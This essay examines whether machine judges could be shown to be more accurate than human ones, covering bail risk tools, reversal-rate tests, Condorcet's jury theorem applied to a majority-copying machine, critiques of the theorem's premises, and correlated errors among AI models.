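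This counts heavily against the claim that any risk algorithm beats a judge, but it doesn't refute the New York study. When the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool was usually harsher, so the two were not compared at the same jailing rate. The tool might rank defendants well and still recommend bail too readily. The New York study compared rankings at equal rates, but it was a simulation. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, to look for ways to improve the tool.

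### When judges override the algorithm

Judges can ignore these tools and often do. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports on research from John Jay College covering 2021 to 2023. New York City's assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies. Judges followed those recommendations about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. According to Hell Gate, they departed from the recommendations more often when the defendant was Black or Hispanic.

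Frequent overrides don't show who was right. A judge may override the tool because they have information it lacks, or because they are more cautious. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with decisions from a US city between 2016 and 2020. Only about 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. So the best judges may have useful private information, but letting every judge override the algorithm made decisions less accurate on this measure.

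Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation partly shields judges from blame if a released defendant is later arrested for a violent crime. If fear of blame makes judges too strict, some of the algorithm's advantage comes from the absence of that fear rather than from better prediction.

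Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons of algorithms with judges have given mixed results, and that the tools have had at most modest effects on real decisions. Yet bail is one of the easiest areas of law to measure. Hasday thinks the three steps rule out most other areas, including tort law, which has no agreed aim. He therefore considers two measures that could apply to legal decisions in general.

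### Which opinion is more persuasive?

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks the law is too indeterminate for anyone to score accuracy directly, so he proposes evaluating the machine by its written opinions. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues for accepting software as a judge if it regularly wins opinion-writing competitions against human judges and is safe from hacking. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would pick the winners. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) calls his proposal a legal version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's.

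Hasday objects that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. In Hasday's example, a father pushes a baby stroller into the park where vehicles are forbidden, and you firmly believe he should not be fined. A brilliant opinion for fining him persuades you that the case is close, but you still think he should not be fined. A one-line opinion in his favour doesn't move you at all, because you already agreed with it. The first opinion was more persuasive, even though you think it reached the wrong result.

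This example isn't quite fair to Volokh. It measures persuasion by how far an opinion moves the reader, but Volokh asks whether the reader ends up thinking the result is legally correct, and the one-line opinion does better on that test.

Good writing can still lead experts to the wrong result. Suppose a judge and a machine disagree in 30 cases, and the judge is right in 18 of them. If experts prefer the machine's opinion in all 12 cases where it is right, and in half of the other 18 because it is better written, they prefer it in 21 of the 30. The machine then looks much better than the judge even though it is less accurate. One safeguard would be to have the machine write an opinion for each side. If the experts found whichever one they read convincing, their approval would be weak evidence of which result was correct.

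Hasday also doubts that people would agree on the experts. Americans have long distrusted "blue-ribbon" panels, and litigants would have little reason to defer to one whose members they didn't choose.

### Agreement with higher courts

Hasday's own measure compares human and machine judges at the same level of a court system by how often they agree with the judges above them, who already have authority over the decision. He argues that a court hierarchy already assumes higher courts are more accurate, and notes that Richard Posner considered a judge's reversal rate a possible measure of performance.

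Hasday contrasts this with a proposal by the scholars David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho to check a government agency's AI against ordinary human decisions in a random set of cases. If human officials at the same level set the standard, every disagreement counts against the machine, so the test can't show that the machine is better than the officials.

For this comparison, courts would have to assign cases at random, so that the machine doesn't get the easy ones. The cases would have to depend on written records, because an appeal court can't check a trial judge's impression of a nervous witness. Hasday would also leave out cases in which the higher court overrules its own precedent, since the lower judge was right to follow it at the time.

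He applies the idea to US immigration courts, using figures from early 2025 or before. About 650 immigration judges hear cases, and people appeal about a fifth of the decisions to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Board then had 23 members, who usually decided appeals alone, from the written record and without a written opinion. With nearly 30,000 appeals a year, each member had to decide about 1,300, or five every working day. About a quarter of the Board's decisions went on to a federal court of appeals, which must hear them. In 2005 one such court said its panels had reversed the Board, in whole or in part, in 40% of cases over the past year.

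Heavy caseloads and frequent reversals give a machine a real chance to do better. Hasday suggests putting machine judges on the Board and comparing how often the federal courts agree with the machines and with the human members.

Reversal rates could be misleading, however, because people choose which cases to appeal. Suppose the human members and the machines each decide 1,000 cases, and the federal courts would reverse 150 of the human decisions and 100 of the machine ones if every case were appealed. The machines explain their decisions, so lawyers spot their mistakes more easily and appeal 90 of the 100, along with 110 sound decisions. The human members give no reasons, and lawyers appeal 90 of their 150 mistakes and 160 sound decisions. The courts then reverse 45% of the appealed machine decisions and only 36% of the appealed human ones, although the machines made fewer mistakes.

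Hasday's answer is a new Reviewing Immigration Court that would automatically review a random sample of the Board's decisions, both human and machine. Some Board members would move up to the new court, and machines would fill their seats. Hasday thinks the Attorney General could probably set this up without new legislation, though he isn't recommending any particular reform.

For the test to have a good chance of telling a 10% reversal rate from a 15% one, the new court would need to review about 700 decisions from each group. Hasday wants all of the court's judges to sit together on each case, so the 1,400 reviews would occupy the whole court for a long time, especially if the judges avoided the haste that caused the Board's mistakes.

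### Accuracy, or skill at predicting superiors?

Even a perfectly run test would measure only agreement, and a machine can agree with the reviewing judges when both are wrong. Suppose each case has two possible verdicts, the reviewing judges are right 80% of the time, and a lower judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A lower judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of cases. One who is right 90% of the time agrees with them in 74%. Under these conditions the more accurate judge scores higher, even though nobody knows which verdicts are correct.

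A machine trained on the reviewers' past decisions can learn their mistakes too, so a high score may not mean it is accurate. If the reviewers are right in 80% of cases and the machine predicts them perfectly, it agrees with them every time but is also right in only 80%. It still scores higher than the judge who is right 90% of the time. The score is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if the machine hasn't learned its reviewers' errors, and a machine built to avoid reversal would learn them.

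In a long-running debate that Hasday mentions, some scholars hold that a lower court without a clear precedent should predict what the higher court would do. On that view, a machine that predicts the higher court perfectly is perfectly accurate. This is plausible for the meaning of a statute, where a lower court's independent reading may only cause confusion. It is much less plausible for questions of fact, such as whether an asylum seeker would face persecution at home, because the answer doesn't depend on what any court thinks.

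Reviewers may also let a decision stand without agreeing with it. The Board, for example, defers to immigration judges on the facts. If reviewers defer, a low reversal rate may only mean that few decisions were bad enough to overturn. A better test would have reviewers decide each case afresh, without knowing what the lower judge decided or whether that judge was human.

A person can predict how judges will rule without being a judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) describes FantasySCOTUS, an online league launched in 2009 for forecasting the outcomes of US Supreme Court cases. The best players were right in up to 85% of cases, and the league's founder later helped to develop an algorithm for the same task. A player with that record would do very well on Hasday's measure, but few people would conclude that the player should be an appellate judge.

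An AI system comes closer to judging when it decides a case from the briefs than when it forecasts the outcome. In June 2024, the lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, decide Supreme Court cases this way. Hasday reports that the model proposed legal standards that neither side had suggested, and that Unikowsky found at least one clearer and easier to apply than anything from the parties or the Court. Unikowsky thought AI might already be more accurate than human judges, but he left it to law professors to create a benchmark that could show this.

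Supreme Court cases would make a poor benchmark on their own. The Court chooses which federal appeals court decisions to review and takes only about 0.1% of them, so its cases are not a random sample. If a model disagrees with the Court, either may be wrong, or the case may be indeterminate. Unikowsky's praise for the model's legal standard is one expert reader's judgement of its quality, which is closer to Volokh's test than to Hasday's.

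## Why might a machine that copies the majority of judges beat a single judge?

Courts with several judges usually settle disagreements by majority vote. Hasday's argument from process relies on a theorem about how often a majority is right and does not use a substitute measure of accuracy.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. Suppose a court must choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. An odd number of judges, *n*, vote, and the verdict with more votes wins. Each judge has the same competence *p*, which is the probability of voting for the correct verdict. The judges are also independent, so one judge's being right does not change the probability that another is right. The probability that the majority is right is then

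*P*(*n*) = Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the results in which more than half the judges are right. With three judges of competence 0.7, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, and all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With eleven such judges the figure is 0.922.

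According to the theorem, if each judge's competence *p* is greater than one half but less than 1, the probability of a correct majority rises as the bench grows and approaches 1. If *p* is less than one half, a larger bench does worse. When *p* is 0.4, a bench of three reaches the right verdict with probability 0.352, and a bench of eleven with probability 0.247.

Suppose two judges join a single judge, and each of the three is right with probability *p* = 0.7. The newcomers change the verdict only if both disagree with the first judge. They correct a mistake with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 and spoil a correct verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, so the court's accuracy rises by 0.084, from 0.7 to 0.784. On a larger bench, two extra judges can change the verdict only when the majority leads by one vote. They are then still more likely to correct a mistake than to spoil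 a correct verdict, in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, or 7 to 3 here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, the share of correct ones settles near *p*, the chance that any one toss is correct, by the law of large numbers. If *p* is even slightly above one half, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be correct. But when *p* is close to one half, the group must be very large. A majority of 1,001 judges who are each right 51% of the time is right only about 74% of the time.

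Both premises are open to doubt, partly because judges who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake. But if both premises hold, a majority vote is much more accurate than a single judge.

### The majority-copying judge

No court could assign eleven judges to every routine decision, so Hasday's machine would predict their votes and follow the majority. Many proposals for automated judging assume the machine will learn from past human decisions, but Hasday argues that only copying the majority gives a reason to think it would be more accurate than a single judge. A machine that imitated one randomly chosen judge would be right 70% of the time, just like the judge, while one that copied the majority of eleven would be right 92% of the time.

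His main example is a motion to dismiss, in which a defendant asks a federal trial court to throw out a lawsuit at the start. The judge assumes that the specific facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true and asks whether they would entitle the plaintiff to anything. The judge has no witnesses to assess, so the machine can read everything the judge reads.

One of Hasday's four preconditions for applying the theorem is that the question has only two possible answers. Here, the court either dismisses the complaint or doesn't. Judges sometimes choose a third option, letting the plaintiff amend the complaint, but Hasday would remove it by making permission to amend an automatic part of one of the two outcomes.

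The condition on each judge is weaker when a question has more than two options. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes an extension by List and Goodin in which the verdict with the most votes wins, and each judge need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. If each judge has a 40% chance of picking the right remedy and a 30% chance of picking each of two wrong ones, a large enough bench will still almost certainly get it right.

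The argument also requires a defined set of judges whom the legal system treats as equally qualified, each equally likely to get the case. The judges of a single federal district meet both conditions if the court assigns cases at random. The machine then has to be more accurate than a randomly assigned judge, but not necessarily more accurate than the best one. Suppose one judge has a competence of 0.9 and two others have 0.6. The majority of the three is right with probability 0.792, which is better than a randomly assigned judge (0.7) but worse than the best judge. If the court could identify that judge and send her every case, copying the majority would make its decisions less accurate.

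Dietrich and Spiekermann report more generally that if everyone in a pool of voters is right more often than wrong, larger groups drawn from it at random do better than smaller ones. The theorem can therefore hold even when judges differ somewhat in accuracy, as long as the majority is compared with a judge chosen at random.

The last precondition is that the judges decide independently. Hasday considers it met because each judge rules on such a motion alone. This prevents one judge from deferring to another, but judges who never confer may still be misled by the same brief.

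Hasday also thinks the method helps answer the objection that nobody can see how a machine reaches its decision. The machine could report its prediction that eight of the eleven judges would dismiss the case. This would explain how it chose the verdict, but not why the complaint is inadequate, which the plaintiff probably wants to know. The prediction for each judge might also come from a model that nobody can interpret.

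### When the machine misreads the majority

Some of the machine's predictions will be wrong. Let *q* be the probability that its verdict matches that of the eleven-judge majority, and suppose that its mismatches are unrelated to whether the majority is right. With only two possible verdicts, the machine is right if it matches a correct majority or departs from a mistaken one. Its accuracy is therefore

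0.922 × *q* + 0.078 × (1 − *q*),

which exceeds a single judge's 0.7 only if *q* is above about 0.74. If *q* is 0.85, the machine is right about 80% of the time, so its prediction errors have cost it more than half of the majority's advantage.

With fewer judges, the machine has to match the majority more often to beat a single judge. A majority of three judges is right only 78.4% of the time, so the machine has to match it more than 85% of the time.

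The machine's mismatches with the majority probably won't be random. They are most likely when the vote would be close, and a narrow majority is weak evidence anyway. If eleven judges of competence 0.7 split six to five, five votes on each side cancel, leaving the equivalent of one judge's opinion, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. A machine with a match rate of 0.85 whose mismatches all fell in these six-to-five cases would be right 86% of the time overall.

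The machine might instead depart from the majority mainly when the majority is right. For example, a machine that learned from old cases might miss a new argument that would persuade most judges. In the worst case, every mismatch is of this kind, and the machine needs a match rate of about 0.78 to equal the single judge. Above that rate, it beats the single judge no matter which cases it mismatches on, provided the theorem's premises hold.

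### How well can machines predict judges?

Hasday thinks existing technology can make the necessary predictions, and cites a commercial service called Pre/Dicta. Pre/Dicta (2023) reports 85% accuracy on motions to dismiss across all 94 federal district courts. For a new judge, the service relies on the records of similar judges, which lowers its accuracy by about three percentage points, according to LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022).

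This 85% measures how often the service predicts the one judge who had the case, so it is not the match rate *q*. The other judges in the district never ruled on the motion, so there is no majority to compare the machine with. More data of the same kind won't solve this. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) draws on 102,721 American civil cases and identifies the presiding judge, but such records don't show how that judge's colleagues would have ruled. Giving many judges the same file would show this, but Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, calls such an experiment impractical, partly because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

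A machine that predicts individual judges accurately could achieve a good match rate if its errors were unrelated. Suppose it predicts each of eleven judges with 85% accuracy, and each judge is right 70% of the time. A predicted vote is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64, and a majority of eleven such votes is right 83% of the time. But a machine that misunderstands a complaint will probably mispredict many of the judges at once. If it always predicted either all eleven judges correctly or all eleven incorrectly, its accuracy would fall to 80%.

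Pre/Dicta's method uses judges' biographies and past rulings, and ignores the facts of the case and the legal precedents. Two lawsuits that looked alike in the data would get the same verdict, even if only one complaint alleged everything the law requires. That may be good enough for a lawyer deciding whether to settle, but a court could hardly dismiss a case on that basis.

Zambrano's own models do use the facts. He collected 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate, a question on which the law gives judges wide discretion. He trained some models each on a single judge's past rulings, and a general model on rulings by many judges. The best single-judge models scored 92.85% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The general model scored 82.63%, despite having 20 to 100 times as much data. The patterns a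 model learned from one judge did not carry over to other judges.

These results support Hasday's plan to predict each judge separately, but they probably overstate how well it would work before a ruling, because the facts used in the models came from the written judgments. A judge who has decided in the mother's favour may give more space to the facts that favour her.

The US Supreme Court offers a better test of the match rate, because all the justices normally vote on the same case. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) reported 71.9% accuracy in predicting individual votes between 1816 and 2015. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on the lower-court decisions, briefs and oral arguments from fourteen years of cases, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted 74% of the votes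 and 82% of the case outcomes. Its accuracy ranged from 67% for Samuel Alito to 86% for Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson.

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, a machine must match their majority about 75% of the time to beat a single judge, assuming its mismatches are unrelated to whether the majority is right. Stiglitz's model exceeded that level by matching the Supreme Court in 82% of cases, but the test covered only 56 cases, of which it matched 46. The Court mostly takes cases that it suspects the lower court got wrong, so always predicting reversal would have matched 41 without reading any of them, only five fewer than the model. The results may also not carry over to trial courts, since the justices hear unusually hard cases but leave unusually full records of their views.

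Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four leading 2025 language models on every case argued in the following term. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

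A machine that copies the majority must predict outcomes, and a system that predicts individual votes well can still do poorly at this. Feldman (2026) points out that a system may get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the outcome if its errors include the pivotal justices. In a five-to-four case, one such error is enough. Players in the forecasting league FantasySCOTUS correctly predicted 81% of votes in Stiglitz's test term but only 76% of outcomes. They beat his model on votes but lost to it on outcomes.

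### From probabilities to a verdict

A prediction usually comes as a probability, such as a 70% chance that a particular judge will grant the motion. The machine then needs a rule for turning several probabilities into one verdict. Hasday describes two. Under his "50% Plus" rule, the machine assigns each judge his or her more likely vote and counts the votes. Under his "Vegas Oddsmaker" rule, it averages the probabilities, which gives the chance that a randomly assigned judge would grant the motion. Stiglitz uses a third rule for the Supreme Court, under which the machine works out which majority is more likely.

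In Hasday's example, judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting the motion, and judge C is certain to deny it. If we count each judge's more likely vote, the result is two to one for granting. But the three judges' average chance of granting it is only 4/9, so the oddsmaker would deny the motion. A majority for granting requires both A and B to vote that way, and if their votes are independent, the probability of this is also 4/9 (2/3 × 2/3).

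But averaging and finding the likelier majority can disagree. Suppose A and B each have an independent 0.72 chance of granting, and C never grants. The average is 0.48, which favors denial, but the probability of a majority to grant is 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.518.

| Chance that each judge grants | Count of likelier votes | Average chance | Chance of a majority to grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 2/3, 0 | 2–1: grant | 0.44: deny | 0.44: deny |
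| 0.72, 0.72, 0 | 2–1: grant | 0.48: deny | 0.518: grant |
| Six judges at 0.55, five at 0 | 6–5: grant | 0.30: deny | 0.03: deny |

Counting each judge's likelier vote performs worst in the last row. It counts six judges who are almost equally likely to vote either way as firm votes to grant the motion, although a majority requires all six.

Hasday prefers averaging in theory because he thinks it better captures the "true" majority opinion, but he worries that it may give predictable judges too much influence, as the second row shows. If C had a 10% chance of granting the motion instead of none, the average would rise to 0.513 and the verdict would change, although C would still almost certainly vote to deny. Averaging is also unsuited to his purpose because it predicts what a single randomly assigned judge would do, and the machine is supposed to beat that judge. The theorem is about majorities,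 so the machine should predict which verdict a majority is more likely to reach.

That rule also requires knowing how far the judges' votes move together. If A and B always voted the same way in Hasday's example, the chance of a majority to grant would be 2/3 instead of 4/9, and the machine should grant the motion. Stiglitz allows for this by simulating each case 10,000 times. Each simulation draws nine votes, with a shared influence that can push them all in the same direction, and the predicted outcome is the one that wins more often. But if judges vote together because they make the same mistakes, the theorem gives less reason to follow their majority.

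In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett (2025) object to a machine that always issues the more likely verdict. Suppose both sides agree that a plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning $1 million. They would probably settle for about $800,000. With the machine, the plaintiff is certain to win and can demand close to the full $1 million. A plaintiff with a 20% chance, whose claim used to be worth about $200,000, gets nothing. Casey and Niblett conclude that the machine would change the law in practice, even though it only predicts what courts already do.

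How serious this is depends on whether such cases have right answers. If they don't, as Casey and Niblett believe of predicted legal outcomes, the machine merely moves money from people with weaker claims to people with stronger ones. If they do, the correct award is either $1 million or nothing, and the theorem gives some reason to think the majority has picked the right one. The machine could preserve the old settlement values by finding for the plaintiff at random in 80% of such cases, but it would then be no more accurate than a randomly assigned judge.

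### Judges who keep deciding freely

A machine that copies the majority of judges needs human decisions to copy, and those decisions must be the judges' own. Hasday illustrates the problem with the US Sentencing Guidelines, which give a range of prison terms for each combination of offence and criminal record. The commission that wrote them in the 1980s started largely from typical past practice, using an analysis of 10,000 cases. Hasday suggests that if the Guidelines had prescribed the median sentence instead of a range, they might have counted as an early version of his machine, at least if the theorem extends from two-way choices to numbers.

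However, the Guidelines preserve the practice of their time, and judges' views have had decades to change. The Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory in 2005, so the commission could in principle update them every year to match the current median. But judges must still start from the Guidelines' range, and appeal courts are less likely to reverse a sentence within it, so the sentences judges now give partly reflect the Guidelines themselves.

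Suppose five judges would sentence the same offender to 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 months without a guideline. The median is 40. If an old guideline recommends 50 months, and the three harshest judges follow it while the other two ignore it, the sentences become 20, 30, 50, 50 and 50 months, and the median rises to 50. At the annual update, the guideline would appear to match current practice exactly, although only one of the five judges would have chosen 50 months without it.

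The real figures are just as hard to interpret. In 2013, leaving aside government-sponsored reductions, judges gave 14,740 sentences below the recommended range and only 1,681 above it. The Guidelines may make sentences harsher than judges would like. But as Hasday notes, judges who would otherwise be more severe may be more willing to follow the Guidelines than lenient judges are, in which case the median could be higher without them.

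Hasday concludes that nothing should have coercive power over the judges whom the machine copies, although they could still see sentencing statistics. If judges felt pressure to follow the machine's verdicts, those verdicts could have the same effect as the Guidelines. The most accurate machine would therefore need human judges with as much discretion as possible, and their sentences for similar crimes would inevitably differ. He suspects that people would then find the human judges' decisions more controversial than the machine's.

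## Can anyone know that the majority theorem's conditions hold?

Hasday defends Condorcet's competence condition by citing judges' legal expertise, and the independence condition by noting that each judge rules alone. Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that defences like these depend on two different meanings of "probability", neither of which supports both conditions. A judge's 0.7 probability of being right may refer to the one case in front of her or to a whole class of cases, such as all criminal trials.

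### One case

The judges' votes in a single trial are independent if we hold fixed everything that could influence more than one judge. Dietrich calls these shared influences the circumstances of the case. They include the fingerprints, the testimony and any discussion among the judges, but also things with no bearing on guilt, such as the heat of the courtroom. Only private matters are then left to chance, such as how well a judge slept or whether she was listening when the witness spoke, and we learn nothing about these for one judge by knowing them for another.

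This defence relies on a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things tend to occur together and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the connection disappears once we hold that cause fixed. For example, coughing and tiredness go together because flu produces both. If flu is their only common cause, then among people with flu, those who cough are no more likely to be tired than those who don't.

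The competence condition now concerns this trial alone. Dietrich imagines an innocent defendant who falsely confesses in court to protect the real murderer. Almost any judge would convict him, so every judge's competence in that case is close to 0. An observer can see that the evidence suggests guilt and can predict that the judges will convict, but their competence is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if he isn't. To find out which, the observer would need to know whether he did it, which is what the trial was supposed to determine. Dietrich claims only that nobody can tell when judges are incompetent in a single case, not that they usually are.

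Holding the circumstances fixed also means that extra votes add little information. If all the judges had the same evidence and reasoned perfectly, hunger and lack of sleep would make no difference and they would all vote the same way, so a court would learn no more from eleven votes than from one.

### A class of cases

Competence is easier to defend across all criminal trials. Misleading cases are presumably the exception, so most judges should be right more than half the time. Dietrich adds that consistent failure would be unstable, because a judge who noticed she was usually wrong could reverse her verdicts and usually be right.

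Over a class of cases, however, the circumstances vary, which makes the votes dependent. Suppose we learn that the first 99 of 100 judges voted for the wrong verdict. The evidence was very probably misleading, so the last judge is probably wrong too. If the votes were independent, we could infer nothing about the last vote from the other 99. Secret ballots and separate rooms don't remove this dependence, since judges who never meet can still believe the same lying witness.

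Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes another link between votes. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, judges are right more often when the defendant is guilty. One judge's correct vote then makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that the other judges are also right. Considering guilty and innocent defendants separately removes this link, but the shared evidence still connects the votes within each group.

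Hasday's two defences therefore can't be combined, because expertise gives a reason to trust judges over many cases, while ruling separately makes their votes independent only within a single case.

### When the majority does worse than one judge

The damage depends on how common misleading cases are. In one imaginary court, each judge is right with probability 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the other 40%. In a second, the probabilities are 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.3 in the other 20%. A single judge's average accuracy is 0.70 in both courts (0.54 + 0.16 in the first, 0.64 + 0.06 in the second). The judges vote independently within each case, as Dietrich allows.

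| Judges voting | Theorem's figure for competence 0.7 | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 | 0.760 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.698 | 0.806 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.608 | 0.800 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

The majority of a very large group of judges is almost always right in straightforward cases and almost always wrong in misleading ones. In the first court, it corrects the mistakes that a single judge makes in 10% of straightforward cases, which is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6% of all cases. But it also gets wrong the 40% of misleading cases that a single judge would have got right, which is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16% of all cases. Accuracy therefore falls by 10 percentage points. In the second court, the majority gains 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and loses 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, so accuracy rises by 10 points.

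A machine that perfectly copied the majority of eleven judges would do slightly worse than a single judge in the first court and better in the second. In the second court, if the machine's mismatches with the majority were unrelated to whether the majority was right, it would have to match the majority about 83% of the time to beat a single judge, compared with 74% if the theorem's conditions held.

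Even slightly misleading cases can cause this. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give an example in which voters are right with probability 0.99 in half of all problems and 0.49 in the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only about half the time, because it gets nearly all the harder problems wrong. They compare this with a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent. The advisers never speak to one another, but they have all read the same reassuring bank figures and learned the same theory.

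### What the revised theorems rescue

Several theorists have responded by dropping the assumption of independence and asking how much of Condorcet's result still holds. In 2004, Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List proposed a model in which all jurors have the same evidence. The truth affects the votes only through that evidence, and the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. A juror is competent if she is more likely than not to reach the same verdict as an ideal reader of the evidence. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reader, but even an ideal interpretation of all the evidence can be incorrect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

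For example, suppose the ideal reader is right in 85% of cases, and each juror agrees with the ideal reader 80% of the time. A juror is right when she reads good evidence correctly or misreads misleading evidence, which happens in 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 71%, of cases. The majority verdict of eleven jurors is right in 84% of cases, and no jury, however large, can do better than 85%.

The model still supports the claim that a majority reads evidence better than one person does. This suits Hasday's main example, the motion to dismiss, better than a trial, because on such a motion the court takes the alleged facts as given and the ideal reader only has to get the law right. A misleading brief could still lead most judges to misread the complaint, and they would then count as incompetent in that case under the model.

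Krishna Ladha, who studied correlated votes in the 1990s, considered an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes one judge from another. This observer thinks it as likely that only the first and third judges are right as that only the second and fifth are. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the observer can treat the votes as if chance first picked one level of competence for the case and each judge then voted independently at that level. Both imaginary courts fit this description, and in one of them the majority does worse than a single judge, so Ladha needed a further assumption. One version requires competence always to be above one half. Another requires the possible levels to form a symmetrical hump around an average above one half. Ladha concluded in 1993 that, under such assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge but usually doesn't approach certainty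 as the number of judges grows.

Dietrich and Spiekermann generalised this result. They still assume that judges are independent within each case, but they replace Condorcet's second condition with a "tendency" to competence. Cases in which judges are right with probability 0.6 must be at least as common as cases at 0.4, cases at 0.8 at least as common as cases at 0.2, and so on for every pair of probabilities that add up to 1. All judges must also be equally competent in any one case. If these conditions hold, larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones. The accuracy of a very large group approaches the share of cases in which judges are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

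One of their illustrations has six levels of competence:

| Competence in the case | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A single judge here is right 57% of the time on average. The first three columns add up to 65%, so the majority's accuracy approaches 65% as the number of judges grows.

Neither imaginary court meets their condition. The first has cases at 0.4 but none at 0.6, and the second has cases at 0.3 but none at 0.7. The majority still does better in the second court, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. An advocate of the majority-copying judge could argue that the condition holds, or that the majority corrects more verdicts in straightforward cases than it spoils in misleading ones. Both claims are about how often different kinds of case arise, which makes them easier to support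 than a claim about one defendant's guilt. But nobody can confirm them by counting, because sorting cases into straightforward and misleading ones requires knowing the right answers.

### Would judging otherwise be pointless?

An advocate might reply that anyone who doubts that judges are competent should also doubt that trials have a point. If judges did no better than chance, a court could toss a coin instead and be right as often in less time. Hardly anyone wants that, so we all seem to accept that judges are competent.

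This is a reasonable argument about judges' overall record, but it can't show that they are competent in a particular case. In the first imaginary court, judges are right 70% of the time, so trials there are worth holding, but 40% of the cases are misleading. Judges' being usually right about other people doesn't make them likely to be right about the man who falsely confessed. Dietrich's point about reversing verdicts doesn't help him either. A judge in that court who reversed every verdict would be right only 30% of the time. To do better, she would have to reverse her verdicts only in the misleading cases, and she can't tell which those are.

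The advocate could answer that nobody needs to know about the single case. A legislature that chooses between human judges and a machine makes a policy for thousands of cases, and Dietrich himself says that justifying majority rule as an institution requires considering all the decisions it will govern. This is a good answer, but it commits the advocate to the reading on which votes are dependent. The reply about pointless trials is then insufficient, because it shows only that judges' average accuracy is above one half. Even a much higher average wouldn't show that a majority is more accurate than a single judge. If judges were always right in 80% of cases and right with probability 0.49 in the rest, a single judge would be right about 90% of the time, but a majority vote among very many judges would be right only about 80% of the time.

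### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A court could also let several AI models vote on the case themselves instead of using predictions of human judges. Different companies build the models, so one might hope their mistakes differ. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.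 One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

These percentages don't tell us how well a panel would do in a court with only two possible verdicts, because any two judges who are both wrong there automatically agree. For such a court, we need to know how often the models are wrong in the same cases. More accurate models have fewer chances to differ, so a fair measure must allow for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, they are halfway between 82% and 100%, so they score 0.5.

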